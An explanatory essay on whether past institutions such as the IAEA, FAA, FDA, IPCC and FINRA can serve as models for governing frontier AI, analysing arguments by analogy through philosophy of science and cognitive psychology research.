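# Past Institutions as Models for Governing AI: The Critique of Reasoning by Analogy

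## The institutions proposed as models for governing AI

People who propose rules for artificial intelligence (AI) often start with an institution that governments built for something else. They suggest an agency like the one that inspects nuclear plants, a certificate like the one an aircraft needs before it carries passengers, or a panel like the one that assesses climate science. They argue by analogy that because a past institution handled a powerful technology, and AI is like that technology in some respect, a similar institution ought to work for AI. The source case is the past technology or institution they draw on, and the target case is the problem they apply it to, here the governance of AI. Some advocates treat the source case as a template to copy, while others want only a limited lesson from it, and it is often unclear which a speaker means.

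### Models, compute and weights

An AI model is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers called weights. Developers set the weights through training, in which computers process huge amounts of text, images and other data and adjust the weights little by little until the model performs well. A frontier model is one of the most capable general models at a given time, such as the latest versions of Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT or Google's Gemini. Compute is the computing power used to train or run a model, and engineers measure it in operations (single arithmetical steps). Training a frontier model takes so much compute that only a few companies can afford it.

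Once training ends, however, the weights are a computer file, and anyone who has the file can copy the model and run it. Some developers release open-weight models, which anyone can download, and a developer cannot take back a model after releasing it. A government that wants to control AI therefore faces a large, costly industrial process whose end product is easy to copy. Most of the comparisons below fit one of these, the process or the product, much better than the other.

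Governments have few settled rules for AI. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a US policy proposal, contrasts AI with nuclear facilities, which are sorted into hazard categories, each with its own required safeguards. AI has no agreed scale of danger, so there are no agreed safeguards for each level. In June 2026, after the US government had begun to hold back new models, a former White House staff member wrote in Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done* that nobody, including officials, knew what a company had to do to get one released. Companies' own promises fill part of the gap. In September 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a White House accord on safety measures, which is voluntary and has no formal enforcement mechanism. A month later about 400 scientists argued that voluntary commitments were not enough and asked for an international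 oversight body, according to Report's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* (2026).

Under these conditions, a precedent is attractive because it offers worked-out answers to questions that might otherwise take years to settle, such as who inspects, what evidence counts, who pays, and what happens to a company that fails. The critics dispute whether those answers suit AI.

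### The main candidates

Seven source cases come up again and again.

- The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, promotes peaceful nuclear technology and watches for its diversion to weapons. OpenAI proposed a counterpart for AI in 2023 and the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, favoured the idea, according to TRT World's *UN backs idea of creating global AI watchdog to tackle misinformation*; the task would be to set safety standards and check that developers meet them.
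- The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) is the agreement under which most states renounce nuclear weapons. The researchers Emery-Xu and colleagues proposed an "NPT+" in 2024, which Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, describes as a mix of limits on the spread of advanced AI, norms of use and shared benefits.
- The Manhattan Project was the American wartime programme that built the atomic bomb. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a similar programme in 2024 so that the United States would acquire advanced AI first.
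- The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies aircraft in the United States. Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), wants a regulator on its pattern with the power to block unsafe frontier models.
- The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether a medicine may go on sale in the United States. Geoffrey Hinton, one of the scientists behind modern AI, wants approval of that kind for AI systems, as reported by Shibu (2026), in *He Helped Create Modern AI*.
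- The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) assesses climate research for governments. The UN took it as the pattern for a new scientific panel on AI, according to Origo's *ENSZ főtitkár* (2026), a Hungarian news report, and Guterres expects better rules once governments understand what AI systems can and cannot do.
- CERN is the European physics laboratory that its member states fund together. Researchers and policy writers cite it as a model for shared AI research.

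These institutions do very different jobs. The FAA and the FDA evaluate products, the IAEA checks how states use nuclear material, the IPCC assesses evidence but does not regulate, and the Manhattan Project was a weapons programme rather than a regulator. The IAEA and the Manhattan Project both come from the early nuclear era, but they suggest opposite policies. Someone who compares AI with nuclear technology may want inspectors to restrain AI development, or a crash programme to develop AI before a rival does. The comparison cannot settle which policy is right, because both sides appeal to it.

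### From scholarship to official proposals

Academic writers made many of these comparisons before governments did. Hatz's survey covers 43 works that draw on nuclear history for lessons about AI, and the oldest predate ChatGPT by years. The IAEA comparison entered public debate in May and June 2023, about six months after ChatGPT's launch, when Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, Guterres and OpenAI all backed it. Comparisons to the Manhattan Project followed. The US energy secretary, Chris Wright, called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2" in February 2025, a few months after the commission's report to Congress. A 2026 commentary in War on the Rocks, a national security publication, concludes that the nuclear analogy for AI has won out over all the others.

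That may be true of talk about AI, but it is less clear for the design of regulators, because the American proposals of 2026 drew on several industries. In May, Hatheway (2026), in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, held up clinical drug trials as the standard of independent testing that AI lacks, while the Trump administration weighed a review of models before release. In July, Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, proposed that AI have a body like FINRA, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority. American brokerage firms pay for FINRA, a private organisation that makes and enforces rules for them while a federal agency supervises it. Under Hassabis's plan, developers would at first submit models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release, and later would have to pass the body's tests to sell in the US market. TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world* contrasts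 this with the FAA model and quotes the news site Axios as saying that the heads of the laboratories differ mainly on who should hold the authority. If so, the choice between the aviation and stockbroking models depends largely on who should have power and little on which industry AI resembles. By then the administration was considering a FINRA-like watchdog of its own, according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026).

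Other proposals draw on other parts of finance or combine several precedents. Representative Pramila Jayapal published a framework in October that would require AI companies to hold a public charter, modeled on federal oversight of national banks. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) notes that it has not yet been introduced as a bill. Lina Khan, a former chair of the Federal Trade Commission, endorsed it in Common Dreams' *Under Jayapal Bill, Every AI Company Would Need a Public Charter* by pointing to banks, drug makers and nuclear operators. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* takes its hazard scale from nuclear facilities and laboratory biosafety levels, and its resident examiners from the supervision of large financial institutions and nuclear power plants.

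The nuclear and climate models remained influential at the international level. The new UN panel released its first assessment in Geneva in July 2026, although Michael Kratsios, the White House technology adviser, had already rejected global governance of AI outright. In *UN Approaching AI From Wrong Side*, Accascina (2026) complained that the UN studies the effects of AI but has no presence where companies make it, and cited the IAEA's inspectors, who work inside nuclear facilities, as proof that it could. In September, 22 leaders signed the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), which asks UN member states to explore an institution able to set standards and enable verification. The call names no past institution, but the Norwegian prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, compared the proposed body to the IAEA, according to News' *Norway, Finland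 propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). The comparison looks more like a way of explaining the idea to the public than a template. The signatories listed in Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* do not include Britain, France, the United States or China, so the two countries that lead in frontier AI, the United States and China, had not endorsed even the general idea.

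The newest comparison is again with finance. Trager (2026) sees little hope of a binding treaty between the United States and China on the pace of AI development, and proposes an international standards organisation modelled on the boards that govern global finance. The proposal appears in *Πώς να επιβραδύνετε τον αγώνα της τεχνητής νοημοσύνης*, the Greek version of a December essay in *Foreign Affairs*.

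### How a comparison shapes policy

The legal scholar Matthijs Maas compiled the fullest catalogue of such comparisons in *AI is Like…*, a review published by the Institute for Law & AI in 2023. He sorted 55 analogies for AI into five groups, according to the aspect of AI each describes, and noted what each tends to bring to policymakers' attention.

| Group | Two of the analogies | What they bring to the fore |
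|---|---|---|
| Essence: what AI is | Black box; field of science | Opacity and weak accountability; openness and sound research practice |
| Operation: how AI works | Agent; autocomplete | Incentives and conflicting goals; bias and basic limits |
| Relation: how people stand towards AI | Tool; animal | Reliability; liability and protection from abuse |
| Function: what people use AI for | Nuclear weapon; electricity | Races between states and proliferation; effects across industry and on inequality |
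| Impact: side effects of AI | Pollutant of society; driver of catastrophic risk | The quality of online information; whether to pause development |

Most of the 55 analogies compare AI itself with something else. Maas points out that proposals to model an institution on an existing one also imply such a comparison. Calling for an IAEA for AI implies that AI is like nuclear material, and calling for a CERN for AI implies that it is like particle physics, though people who make these proposals usually don't argue for the comparison. The choice of model then affects which of AI's problems seem to need a global response, and whether a new organisation seems feasible.

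Maas distinguishes five stages at which a comparison can influence policy. It can steer invention and investment. The phrase "computer on wheels", for example, helped keep engineers interested in electric cars after General Motors cancelled an early model. It can influence which scholars study a technology, as when the similarity between software code and legal text drew lawyers to study code. At the third stage, it affects which problems reach the regulatory agenda. Campaigners against landmines and blinding lasers succeeded partly by emphasizing the injuries these weapons cause, an approach that has worked less well against "killer robots".

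The fourth stage is the framing of the policy. Officials who call AI a product will turn to product safety law, which fits some harms. But that law does little to address risks that arise while a developer is still building the model, or damage to fundamental rights that would not count as consumer harm.

The last of these institutions is the courts. Artists who sued the makers of image generators called the programs collage tools that store compressed copies of their work, which suggests infringement. Others replied that a better comparison is an art inspector who takes every possible measurement of a picture, which suggests fair use or no copyright issue at all. People also disagreed about how to apply Section 230, the American law that shields websites from liability for what their users post. The law might cover a chatbot if it is like a search engine, but the company behind it is liable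 if the chatbot creates content. *Congress Should Pass AI Law to Reassure the Public* (Schonander and MacCarthy, 2026) reports that there is now general agreement that Section 230 does not protect companies that provide generative AI.

It is harder to say how much the comparison influences policy in such cases. Maas's examples come mostly from legal and historical scholarship, and they show a metaphor and a policy occurring together. The US military called the internet a "domain" of conflict alongside land, sea, air and space, and it gained Cyber Command. The Regulatory Review's *Why Metaphors Matter in AI Law and Policy* says the label helped justify the command. This is easier to defend than the claim that the label created it, since the armed forces had other reasons to want one. Maas does not argue against analogies, which he thinks policymakers can hardly avoid. According to Making Science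 Public's *Metaphors for AI*, later research has moved from cataloguing metaphors for AI to criticising their effects, though that overview found no academic study devoted to the metaphors of AI safety.

### One system, three regulators

An episode from June 2026 shows how the description of AI affects which institution seems suited to govern it. On 12 June the US Department of Commerce notified Anthropic that its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, came under the Export Administration Regulations (Dasgupta, 2026, *Weighing The Implications Of The Anthropic Export Directive*). Those regulations cover goods with both military and civilian uses. The directive barred all foreign nationals from using the models, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, and the company took both offline for everyone. Broadband Breakfast's *Anthropic Said Friday it Took Its Latest AI Models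 Offline* (2026) called the directive the government's most significant step so far to restrict access to advanced AI. The government was treating the models as something close to a weapon. On that view, the main question is who may have them, and an export control office is the natural body to decide.

Officials apparently believed that someone had found a way around Fable 5's safety controls. According to Aydoğan Ağlarcı's *Anthropic disables Fable 5, Mythos 5 after US directive* (2026), Anthropic replied that the flaw was minor, that competing models could do the same things, and that so narrow a problem should not force the recall of a commercial model with hundreds of millions of users. These are the arguments of a manufacturer facing a recall. They are suited to a consumer protection agency such as the Federal Trade Commission, or to a liability suit, where a judge can ask whether the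 product is defective by the standards of its market.

A third description treats AI as a utility. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has said that he foresees intelligence as "a utility, like electricity or water", sold by the meter (Gizmodo, *Sam Altman Says Intelligence Will Be a Utility*). In many American states, a public commission regulates the electricity monopoly by setting retail rates and approving large investments, as Glosser (2026) explains in an article about power for data centres, *How State Utility Regulators Are Shaping AI Infrastructure Deployment*. Such a commission would have had no role in dealing with a way round safety controls, but it would have had a large one in deciding who gets service and on what terms. That question arose while export controls were in force, when the Commerce Department let roughly a hundred American institutions use Anthropic's most capable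 model. Accascina objected that people elsewhere, who also live with the technology's effects, had no say in the matter. *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the government later lifted the controls and that access began to return on 1 July.

All three descriptions are true of Fable 5, just as a car is a consumer product and also needs a licensed driver. The choice of regulator therefore depended on a view about which harm matters most, not on the facts about the software. But an institution built around one description will have the staff and legal powers for that one. A Senate bill from Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would have developers submit frontier models to the Energy Department before deployment, as described in Reason's *Democrats and Republicans Both Want To Regulate AI* (2026). That department maintains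 the American nuclear arsenal and has no particular experience with consumer complaints.

### Four claims in the critique

Critics of these comparisons usually make several objections at once. Separating the objections helps, because evidence for one often doesn't support the others.

The similarity claim is that advocates pick precedents for surface similarity, a likeness in visible features such as how dangerous both technologies are. A sound comparison needs structural similarity, a likeness in the causal relations that produced the outcome of the source case. The usual grounds for comparing AI with nuclear technology are that both can transform societies, have civilian and military uses, and can do enormous harm. None of this explains why nuclear inspection works where it does. A precedent chosen for a poor reason may still fit, so the claim is about how people choose precedents and leaves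 open whether their choices are wrong.

Critics who make the precondition claim hold that AI lacks several conditions without which the institution in the source case would not have worked. War on the Rocks gives the example of nuclear weapons. States that own them guard them closely and want nobody else to have access to them, whereas an AI company earns money by spreading its models as widely and quickly as it can. A system of control that relies on the owner's wish to keep the technology locked up would lose its basis if applied to AI.

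The history claim is that advocates remember the past they draw on somewhat inaccurately. The IAEA has had trouble with enforcement, and the American Baruch Plan of 1946, the most ambitious early plan for international control of atomic energy, failed. Someone who copies an institution for its success needs to know how far it succeeded and whether the institution caused that success.

The last claim, crowding out, is that a familiar comparison keeps people from seeing other options. Maas lists this among the risks of careless analogy, since choosing one comparison hides the fact that several are always possible. It is the hardest of the four claims to test, because proposals that were never made can't be counted. Even people who advise against searching for the right model rely on precedents. In IPS Journal's *Everyone involved, no one in charge*, a former official of the Organisation for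 Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) urges governments to start from the problem and from what a new body needs to do, without waiting for the perfect institutional fit, but supports this advice with the examples of the International Energy Agency, the Financial Action Task Force and the OECD's own forum on corporate tax avoidance. The range of models on offer in Washington by late 2026 counts against the claim in its simplest form, since the nuclear comparison did not drive out aviation, medicine or banking. Almost all of these models still copied an existing regulator, though, so precedents as a group may have crowded out designs that weren't based on one.

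## What an argument from a past case has to show

Critics say that advocates choose precedents by surface similarity, or that AI lacks the conditions that made a past institution possible. Both criticisms assume that some similarities matter and others don't. Philosophers, psychologists and computer scientists have spent decades trying to work out which ones matter. Most of their examples come from science and everyday life, but their reasoning applies to institutions with little change.

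### The form of the argument

The first premise of an argument by analogy is that the source case has features F and outcome G. The second is that the target case also has F. The conclusion is that the target case will probably have G. This is only probable because the target case may lack G even when both premises are true.

In *A Logical Approach to Reasoning by Analogy*, the computer scientists Davies and Russell use two cars to illustrate the problem. Bob and John both own a 1982 Mustang with the same design and engine. If John's car is worth about $3,500, Bob's probably is too, but if John's car is red, that gives us no reason to think Bob's is. Both arguments have the same form and rest on the same similarities, but only the first is good, so whatever makes it good must lie outside the premises.

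How much an analogy has to show also depends on how much someone concludes from it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) distinguishes arguments that raise the probability of a conclusion from arguments that only make it worth investigating. In 1934 the pharmacologist Schaumann noticed that a new compound, meperidine, made mice curl their tails into an S, which only morphine had done before. He guessed that it might also relieve pain. The curled tails were a good reason to test the drug, and the tests proved him right, but the tails alone would not have justified prescribing it. Likewise, the claim that governments should set up an IAEA for AI needs much better support than the claim that the idea deserves study. Easwaran, in *By Parallel Reasoning*, a review of a book on the subject, remarks that people typically use analogies in areas they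 don't yet understand well enough for stronger arguments, and AI governance is such an area.

### Why a longer list of likenesses is not enough

Counting likenesses is not a reliable way to judge an analogy. The nineteenth-century philosopher John Stuart Mill thought that if two things agree in nine out of ten known properties, the probability that they agree in a further one is 0.9. But nobody knows how to count properties. "Dangerous" could be one likeness between AI and nuclear technology, or it could be four (dangerous to cities, to soldiers, to governments, and to the people who build it). The list of properties is also a biased sample, because an advocate of the analogy will look for likenesses and a critic will look for differences.

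Some similarities also have no bearing on the conclusion. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives an example from the philosopher Peter Achinstein. The relation "has the same colour as" among swans follows the same logical rules as "is congruent with" among line segments. Swans of the same colour often gather in groups, but no one would expect congruent line segments to do so.

In the 1960s, the philosopher of science Mary Hesse offered a better way to sort likenesses, using terms she took partly from John Maynard Keynes. *Analogy in the natural sciences* (Bartha, 2015) reproduces her simplest example, in which someone wonders whether there are people on the Moon. Hesse calls the known likenesses the positive analogy, such as the Earth and the Moon both being spherical. The negative analogy is the known differences, such as the Earth having an atmosphere and the Moon having none. The neutral analogy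 is the features of the source (the Earth) that may or may not hold in the target (the Moon), which here means having inhabitants.

If we assume for now that inspection did contain nuclear weapons, we can sort the comparison between nuclear technology and AI in her way, roughly as follows.

| Feature | Nuclear weapons | Frontier AI | Part of the analogy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can do enormous harm | Yes | Yes | Positive |
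| Has civilian and military uses | Yes | Yes | Positive |
| Needs a large industrial process | Yes | Yes, for training | Positive |
| Costs almost nothing to copy | No | Yes, once someone has the weights | Negative |
| Most states accept inspectors | Yes | Unknown | Neutral |
| Inspection can contain it | Granted | Unknown | Neutral; the conclusion at issue |

There are more positive rows than negative ones, but no row gives the reason inspection worked. Hesse saw this gap. She called relations between the source and the target horizontal, and relations within one case vertical. The Moon's similarity to the Earth in shape is horizontal, while the dependence of human life on air is a vertical relation on Earth. She required the vertical relations to be causal, and she rejected an analogy if the target was known to lack something essential to them. The Moon's lack of air therefore outweighs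 its roundness and would outweigh any number of similar likenesses.

The psychologist Dedre Gentner, who studied how people understand comparisons, draws a similar distinction in *Structure-Mapping* (1983) between attributes, which belong to one object, and relations, which hold between objects. When people hear that an atom is like the solar system, they conclude that electrons revolve around the nucleus as planets revolve around the sun, but not that the nucleus is yellow. They also select among relations. The sun is both hotter and more massive than the planets, but only the difference in mass carries over to the atom, because mass belongs with attraction and orbit in one connected system. Gentner calls this preference for connected relations systematicity. She calls a comparison a mere appearance match when the two things share attributes but no relations, like the sun and a sunflower.

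Surface similarity between technologies is close to a mere appearance match, because it rests on shared attributes, such as being dangerous. Structural similarity requires a shared causal relation, for example that nobody could build either technology without a material that inspectors could count. Gentner's *Analogy* (2025) still defines analogy by a shared system of relations, whether or not the things themselves are alike.

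But her theory describes how people interpret an analogy, and she treats whether to believe it as a separate question. A closer match can even make an argument weaker. For example, microbes live in frozen lakes in Antarctica, so perhaps simple life could exist on Mars. Antarctica is more like present-day Mars than the Mars of 3.5 billion years ago, which was probably warmer. But cold makes it harder for life to survive, so the Antarctic microbes are better evidence for life on ancient Mars, despite the looser match. Similarly, if inspection worked despite rivalry between superpowers, it would be more likely to work for a technology that caused no such rivalry, even though that technology would be less like nuclear weapons.

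### The missing premise

In *By Parallel Reasoning* (2009), the philosopher Paul Bartha starts with the link between F and G rather than with overall likeness. He holds that a good analogical argument must state a clear relationship that can be generalized, which amounts to two conditions. There must be an explicit connection between F and G in the source case, such as a cause, a mathematical proof or a strong correlation. There must also be reason to think the same kind of connection could hold in the target, with no known difference that would prevent it.

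Bartha's method is easiest to see in geometry. The square has the largest area of all rectangles with a given perimeter, so we might guess that the cube has the largest volume of all boxes with a given surface area. To assess the guess, Bartha would write out a proof for rectangles, mark every assumption it uses, and check whether any of them is known to fail in three dimensions. He would not count the ways in which rectangles resemble boxes. For an institution, an explanation of why it worked replaces the proof, and the preconditions for its success replace the assumptions.

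Davies and Russell ask for something stronger, a premise that would make the conclusion certain. They call it a determination rule. In its simplest form, any two cases that are alike in F must be alike in G:

for all x and y, if F(x) = F(y), then G(x) = G(y).

Someone can know that F determines G without knowing which G goes with which F. A car buyer may know that make, model, design, engine, condition and year determine the price, yet not know what a 1982 Mustang costs. The buyer can then infer the price of every car of the same description from one sale. Those features don't determine colour, so the argument about the red car fails.

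The source and the target are alike in F, so by the rule they are also alike in G. Since the source has G, the target has it too. Without the rule, their likeness in F doesn't show that the target has G. Adding more likenesses is unnecessary if F already determines G, and the conclusion still doesn't follow if the longer list doesn't determine G either.

Davies and Russell show the effect with a small program that has to work out Jack's native language. Jack is British, male and six feet tall. Giuseppe is also male and six feet tall, but Italian. Jill is British, female and two inches shorter. The program has a rule that nationality determines native language (with an exception for the Swiss), so it finds Jill and concludes that Jack speaks English. It ignores Giuseppe, even though he has more in common with Jack. A policymaker who looks for the past technology most like AI overall could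 easily choose one that, like Giuseppe, shares many features with the case at hand but not the one that determines the answer.

A long list of likenesses can still be useful when we don't know which features determine the outcome, because it is more likely than a short one to include them. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shared with the "electrical fluid" of the laboratory, such as its colour, its crooked path and its power to melt metals. He correctly suggested that lightning might share a thirteenth, attraction to pointed metal rods, though he knew of no cause connecting it to the other twelve. But Franklin also wrote "Let the experiment be made", and a rod costs little to put up. Governments can't test a global inspectorate as cheaply, and a list of likenesses drawn up to promote one is unlikely to be a fair sample of the causes that matter.

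The main objection to determination rules is that we seldom have one. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, establishing the rule is at least as hard as justifying the original analogy. Researchers who test drugs on animals, for example, don't know every factor that might affect the result. *Analogical Reasoning as an Inference Scheme*, a later article in the philosophy journal *Dialogue*, similarly objects that the approach turns analogy into pure deduction. In *Determination, uniformity, and relevance* (1988), Davies also developed a statistical version, which he called uniformity, for links that usually hold but not always. This weaker kind of link is the most anyone can expect with institutions, since no set of features guarantees that a treaty will work.

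The philosopher John Norton rejects the search for general rules and argues in *The Material Theory of Induction* that each good analogy depends on a particular fact about the two cases, which people have to investigate. A plausible causal link in the source case isn't enough. Sound waves and water waves travel through a medium, so nineteenth-century physicists inferred that light waves must have one too, which they called the ether. The link was real for sound and water, but light turned out to need no medium.

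Norton prefers the way engineers treat the Reynolds analogy, the idea that a fluid flowing through a pipe loses momentum and heat to the walls by the same mechanism. They wrote the analogy as an equation between two measurable quantities and tested it, without needing to count the ways heat resembles momentum. It holds approximately for gases in turbulent flow but fails for liquids and for smooth flow. Norton disagrees with Davies and Russell about the logic of analogy, but their views lead to much the same requirement. Someone who cites a precedent for AI has to state the link and offer evidence that it holds for AI.

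### An example: from nuclear inspection to AI

Consider the argument "inspection contained a dangerous technology, so it can contain AI". Its missing premise, written out, is: *any two technologies that are alike in being dangerous are alike in whether inspection can contain them.*

The danger of a technology explains why people want inspections, but not how inspections could work. Some disease germs are very dangerous, but a tiny sample can grow into a large stock within days, so an inspector who measures a laboratory's stock on Monday learns little about its stock on Friday. If counting the material works for uranium but fails for germs, then it doesn't work for every dangerous technology. Limiting the rule to "dual-use" technologies, which have both civilian and military uses, doesn't solve the problem, because vaccine makers grow germs too.

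If we replace "dangerous" with "depends on a scarce, countable input", the premise becomes that when two technologies both require such an input, inspection can contain either both or neither. This may also be false, but it at least describes a mechanism. A nuclear bomb needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium, which are hard to make, and IAEA safeguards include accounting for such material. An inspector who can account for all of it can tell whether someone has diverted enough for a weapon. Training a frontier model takes a great many advanced chips, which few factories can make, so the premise might apply to AI. Researchers can look for evidence of how many chips a dangerous model requires, whether that number is falling, and whether a government could hide them.

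Even if all the answers are favourable, they support only part of the conclusion. The argument might show that inspectors can find out who is training a frontier model, because training takes scarce chips. Copying the finished weights doesn't, so the argument gives no reason to think inspectors could stop the model from spreading after a release or a theft. "Contain" here covers both detecting training and preventing spread, and the argument has to support each separately.

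The better we understand the mechanism, the less the argument depends on the past case. Norton makes this point about Galileo, who saw bright points on the Moon ahead of the advancing sunlight and inferred that they were mountain tops. Galileo compared them with mountains on Earth at sunrise, but once he had concluded that the changing dark patches were shadows, he could have used a head turning in lamplight instead, where the light catches the tip of the nose first. Someone who understands why counting inputs works could likewise apply the idea to chips without mentioning uranium. The nuclear case still helps with what no one can work out in advance, such as how often states cheat and what other states do when they find out.

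### When an institution needs several things at once

A countable input is unlikely to be the only precondition. An inspection regime might also need states to admit inspectors, inspectors to be able to tell permitted from forbidden activity, violations to be penalized, and leading powers to prefer shared limits to a race. Suppose, using invented numbers for illustration, that the institution in the source case needed all five conditions and that each has a 0.7 probability of holding for AI.

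If the five preconditions are independent, the probability that all of them hold is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 0.17. If one underlying fact decides them all, so that they always hold or fail together, the probability is 0.7. This is the maximum, since five conditions together are never more probable than any one of them. If three of the five depend entirely on relations between the United States and China, and the other two are independent of those relations and of each other, the probability is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 0.34. The probability can also fall below 0.17 if the preconditions conflict. For instance, strict rules to protect company secrets might persuade states to admit inspectors but prevent the inspectors from seeing what they need.

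For someone who wants to copy an institution whole, a plan with a 0.7 chance of success will probably work, while one with a 0.17 chance will fail about five times out of six. This difference is easy to miss because each precondition looks fairly safe on its own. If the preconditions are independent, each would need a probability of about 0.87 just to give the copy an even chance of working. Counting similarities makes the problem even easier to miss. With independent preconditions, the most probable result is that exactly four of the five hold, with a probability of 0.36. An observer would call that a close resemblance, but the copied institution would still fail.

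The remedy depends on how the preconditions are related. If several have a common cause, such as an understanding between the two leading powers, it makes sense to work on that cause first. If they are independent, it may be better to build something that needs fewer of them. If a body needs only two of the five, the probability that both hold is 0.49. This is one reason to prefer a limited lesson to a template, which needs every precondition of the original, including any that its advocates haven't noticed.

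The calculation underestimates the copy's chance of working in some ways and overestimates it in others. It treats each precondition as either present or absent, but an inspectorate with weak penalties may still do some good. It also ignores that an institution may create some of what it needs, as a compulsory register of chips would make chips easier to count. But five conditions can all be necessary without being sufficient, so even 0.7 is only an upper limit on the copy's chance of working as the original did. None of these figures is the probability that governments can control AI, because an institution of a different design might not need the same five things.

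### Which differences count

People who reject an analogy often list differences, but such a list proves as little as a list of similarities. Gentner points out that a battery differs from a reservoir in size, shape, colour and substance, but the comparison still holds because both store energy and release it to provide power. Even fundamental differences can be harmless. Hesse rejected analogies in which the target lacks an essential property of the source, but the Stanford Encyclopedia objects that what counts as essential depends on the conclusion. The square is a good guide to the cube, for example, despite the basic difference that rectangles have two dimensions and boxes have three.

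A difference between the source and the target counts against the argument only if it breaks the link between F and G. To find out whether it does, we have to ask how the outcome came about in the source case, and whether it would still have come about if the source had been like the target in this respect.

How much a difference between nuclear weapons and AI weakens the analogy depends on why nuclear control worked. For example, governments built the first nuclear weapons, while private companies build frontier models. If nuclear control worked because inspectors could count a scarce input, ownership may not matter much, and the IAEA does inspect privately owned nuclear plants. If it depended on owners who wanted to keep the technology to themselves, the difference is a serious problem for the argument, because AI companies don't share that wish.

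Other differences matter even though they seem trivial. Radiation helps inspectors detect and measure nuclear material. Computer chips aren't radioactive, so anyone who applies the nuclear model to them has to find a substitute, perhaps the electricity that a large data centre uses. A difference can also help the argument. Many countries have uranium ore, but only a handful of factories make the most advanced chips, which could make the input to AI easier to track at its origin.

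A difference that breaks the link defeats the argument but doesn't show that its conclusion is false. Inspection of AI might succeed for reasons that have no counterpart in nuclear history. Critics also need a link when they argue from history. Hatz draws cautionary lessons from the nuclear precedent about what won't work for AI, and these lessons are also analogies. "The Baruch Plan failed, so international control of AI will fail" has the standard form, with failure as the outcome. Anyone who makes that argument has to state what caused the plan to fail and show that the same cause applies to AI.

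## Why some precedents come to mind and persuade

People can't test an analogy until someone has thought of it, so they narrow down the precedents before they begin to argue, mostly by remembering some cases and not others. Psychologists have studied how this happens, and the cases people remember most easily are often not the most helpful.

### Missing a useful case

Gick and Holyoak (1980), in *Analogical Problem Solving*, asked American students how a doctor could use rays to destroy a stomach tumour that surgeons can't remove, without destroying healthy tissue. Strong rays would destroy both the tumour and the healthy tissue in front of it, while weak rays would harm neither. One good answer is to aim several weak rays at the tumour from different directions, so that they are strong only where they meet.

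Some of the students had first read a story about a general who wants to capture a fortress. Many roads lead to it, but all are mined with explosives that a large force would set off and a small group would not. The general splits his army into small groups, which take different roads and arrive together. Soldiers and rays have little in common on the surface, but the two problems have nearly the same structure.

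In one experiment, 8% of the students who had read no story found the answer, compared with 76% of those who had read about the general (counting partial answers). But the researchers had told the second group that the story might help. In a later experiment, students memorised three stories, including the general's, as if for a recall test, and then tried the puzzle. With a hint that one of the stories might help, 11 of 12 students solved it (92%). Without the hint, only 3 of 15 did (20%), and two of those three said they hadn't considered using the stories. Both groups remembered the general's story equally well, so most of the students without a hint knew what they needed but didn't see that it applied.

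The hint mattered less when students read only the general's story. Of 37 students, 43% solved the puzzle before any hint, including two who solved it before reading the story, and 76% had solved it by the end. These groups are small, but Bauernschmidt repeated the comparison in *Analogical problem solving and prospective memory* and also found that students did significantly better with a hint.

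Later research found that people tend to recall cases that share visible features with the new one, even when a case with the same underlying relations would be more useful, according to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science. Some psychologists objected that we can learn little about ordinary memory from having people memorise stories in a laboratory, since people come up with many more analogies when they want to persuade someone. Trench and Minervino answered this in 2015 by using popular films that their participants had already seen, such as *Jurassic Park*. They described a situation with the same structure as one in a film and asked for a persuasive analogy. 70% of participants used the film when the situation also looked like it, compared with 30% when it didn't.

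Experts are better at recalling cases by their underlying structure. In everyday life, things that look alike often work alike, so surface similarity is a reasonable first guide in a familiar field. It is a poorer guide to a new technology, because nobody has yet had the chance to learn which of its visible features go with which causes.

### What people do with an analogy they are given

In a public debate, most people don't have to search their memories for a precedent, because a politician or a newspaper supplies one. Spellman and Holyoak (1992) studied this situation in *If Saddam Is Hitler Then Who Is George Bush?* On the first two days of the American-led war against Iraq in January 1991, they asked students to suppose that Saddam Hussein was like Hitler, and to match the other people and countries with their counterparts in the Second World War. Pairing parts of the source case with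 parts of the target case in this way is called mapping.

The researchers analysed the answers of 42 students who knew enough about the war. Of these, 21 matched President Bush with Roosevelt and the United States with itself, and 13 matched Bush with Churchill and the United States with Britain. Only eight matched Bush with the leader of one country and the United States with a different country. Most students therefore drew a consistent analogy, but they disagreed about which one. Supporters of "an IAEA for AI" may disagree in a similar way. Some may see computer chips as the counterpart of uranium, and others the weights of finished models. Chips and weights would need quite different inspectors.

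Giving people an analogy can also narrow their search for alternatives. Gick and Holyoak asked students to write down every solution they could think of. Not counting the answer with several weak rays, students who had read no story proposed 2.12 solutions on average, and those who had read about the general proposed 1.17. Among students without a story, 28% suggested shielding the healthy tissue or making it less sensitive, compared with 2% of those who had read the story. This is some of the best evidence for the critics' claim that familiar precedents crowd out other ideas. But the puzzle had one very good answer, and students who had found it had less reason to keep looking. Governments that copy an existing regulator can't be as sure that they have found the best design.

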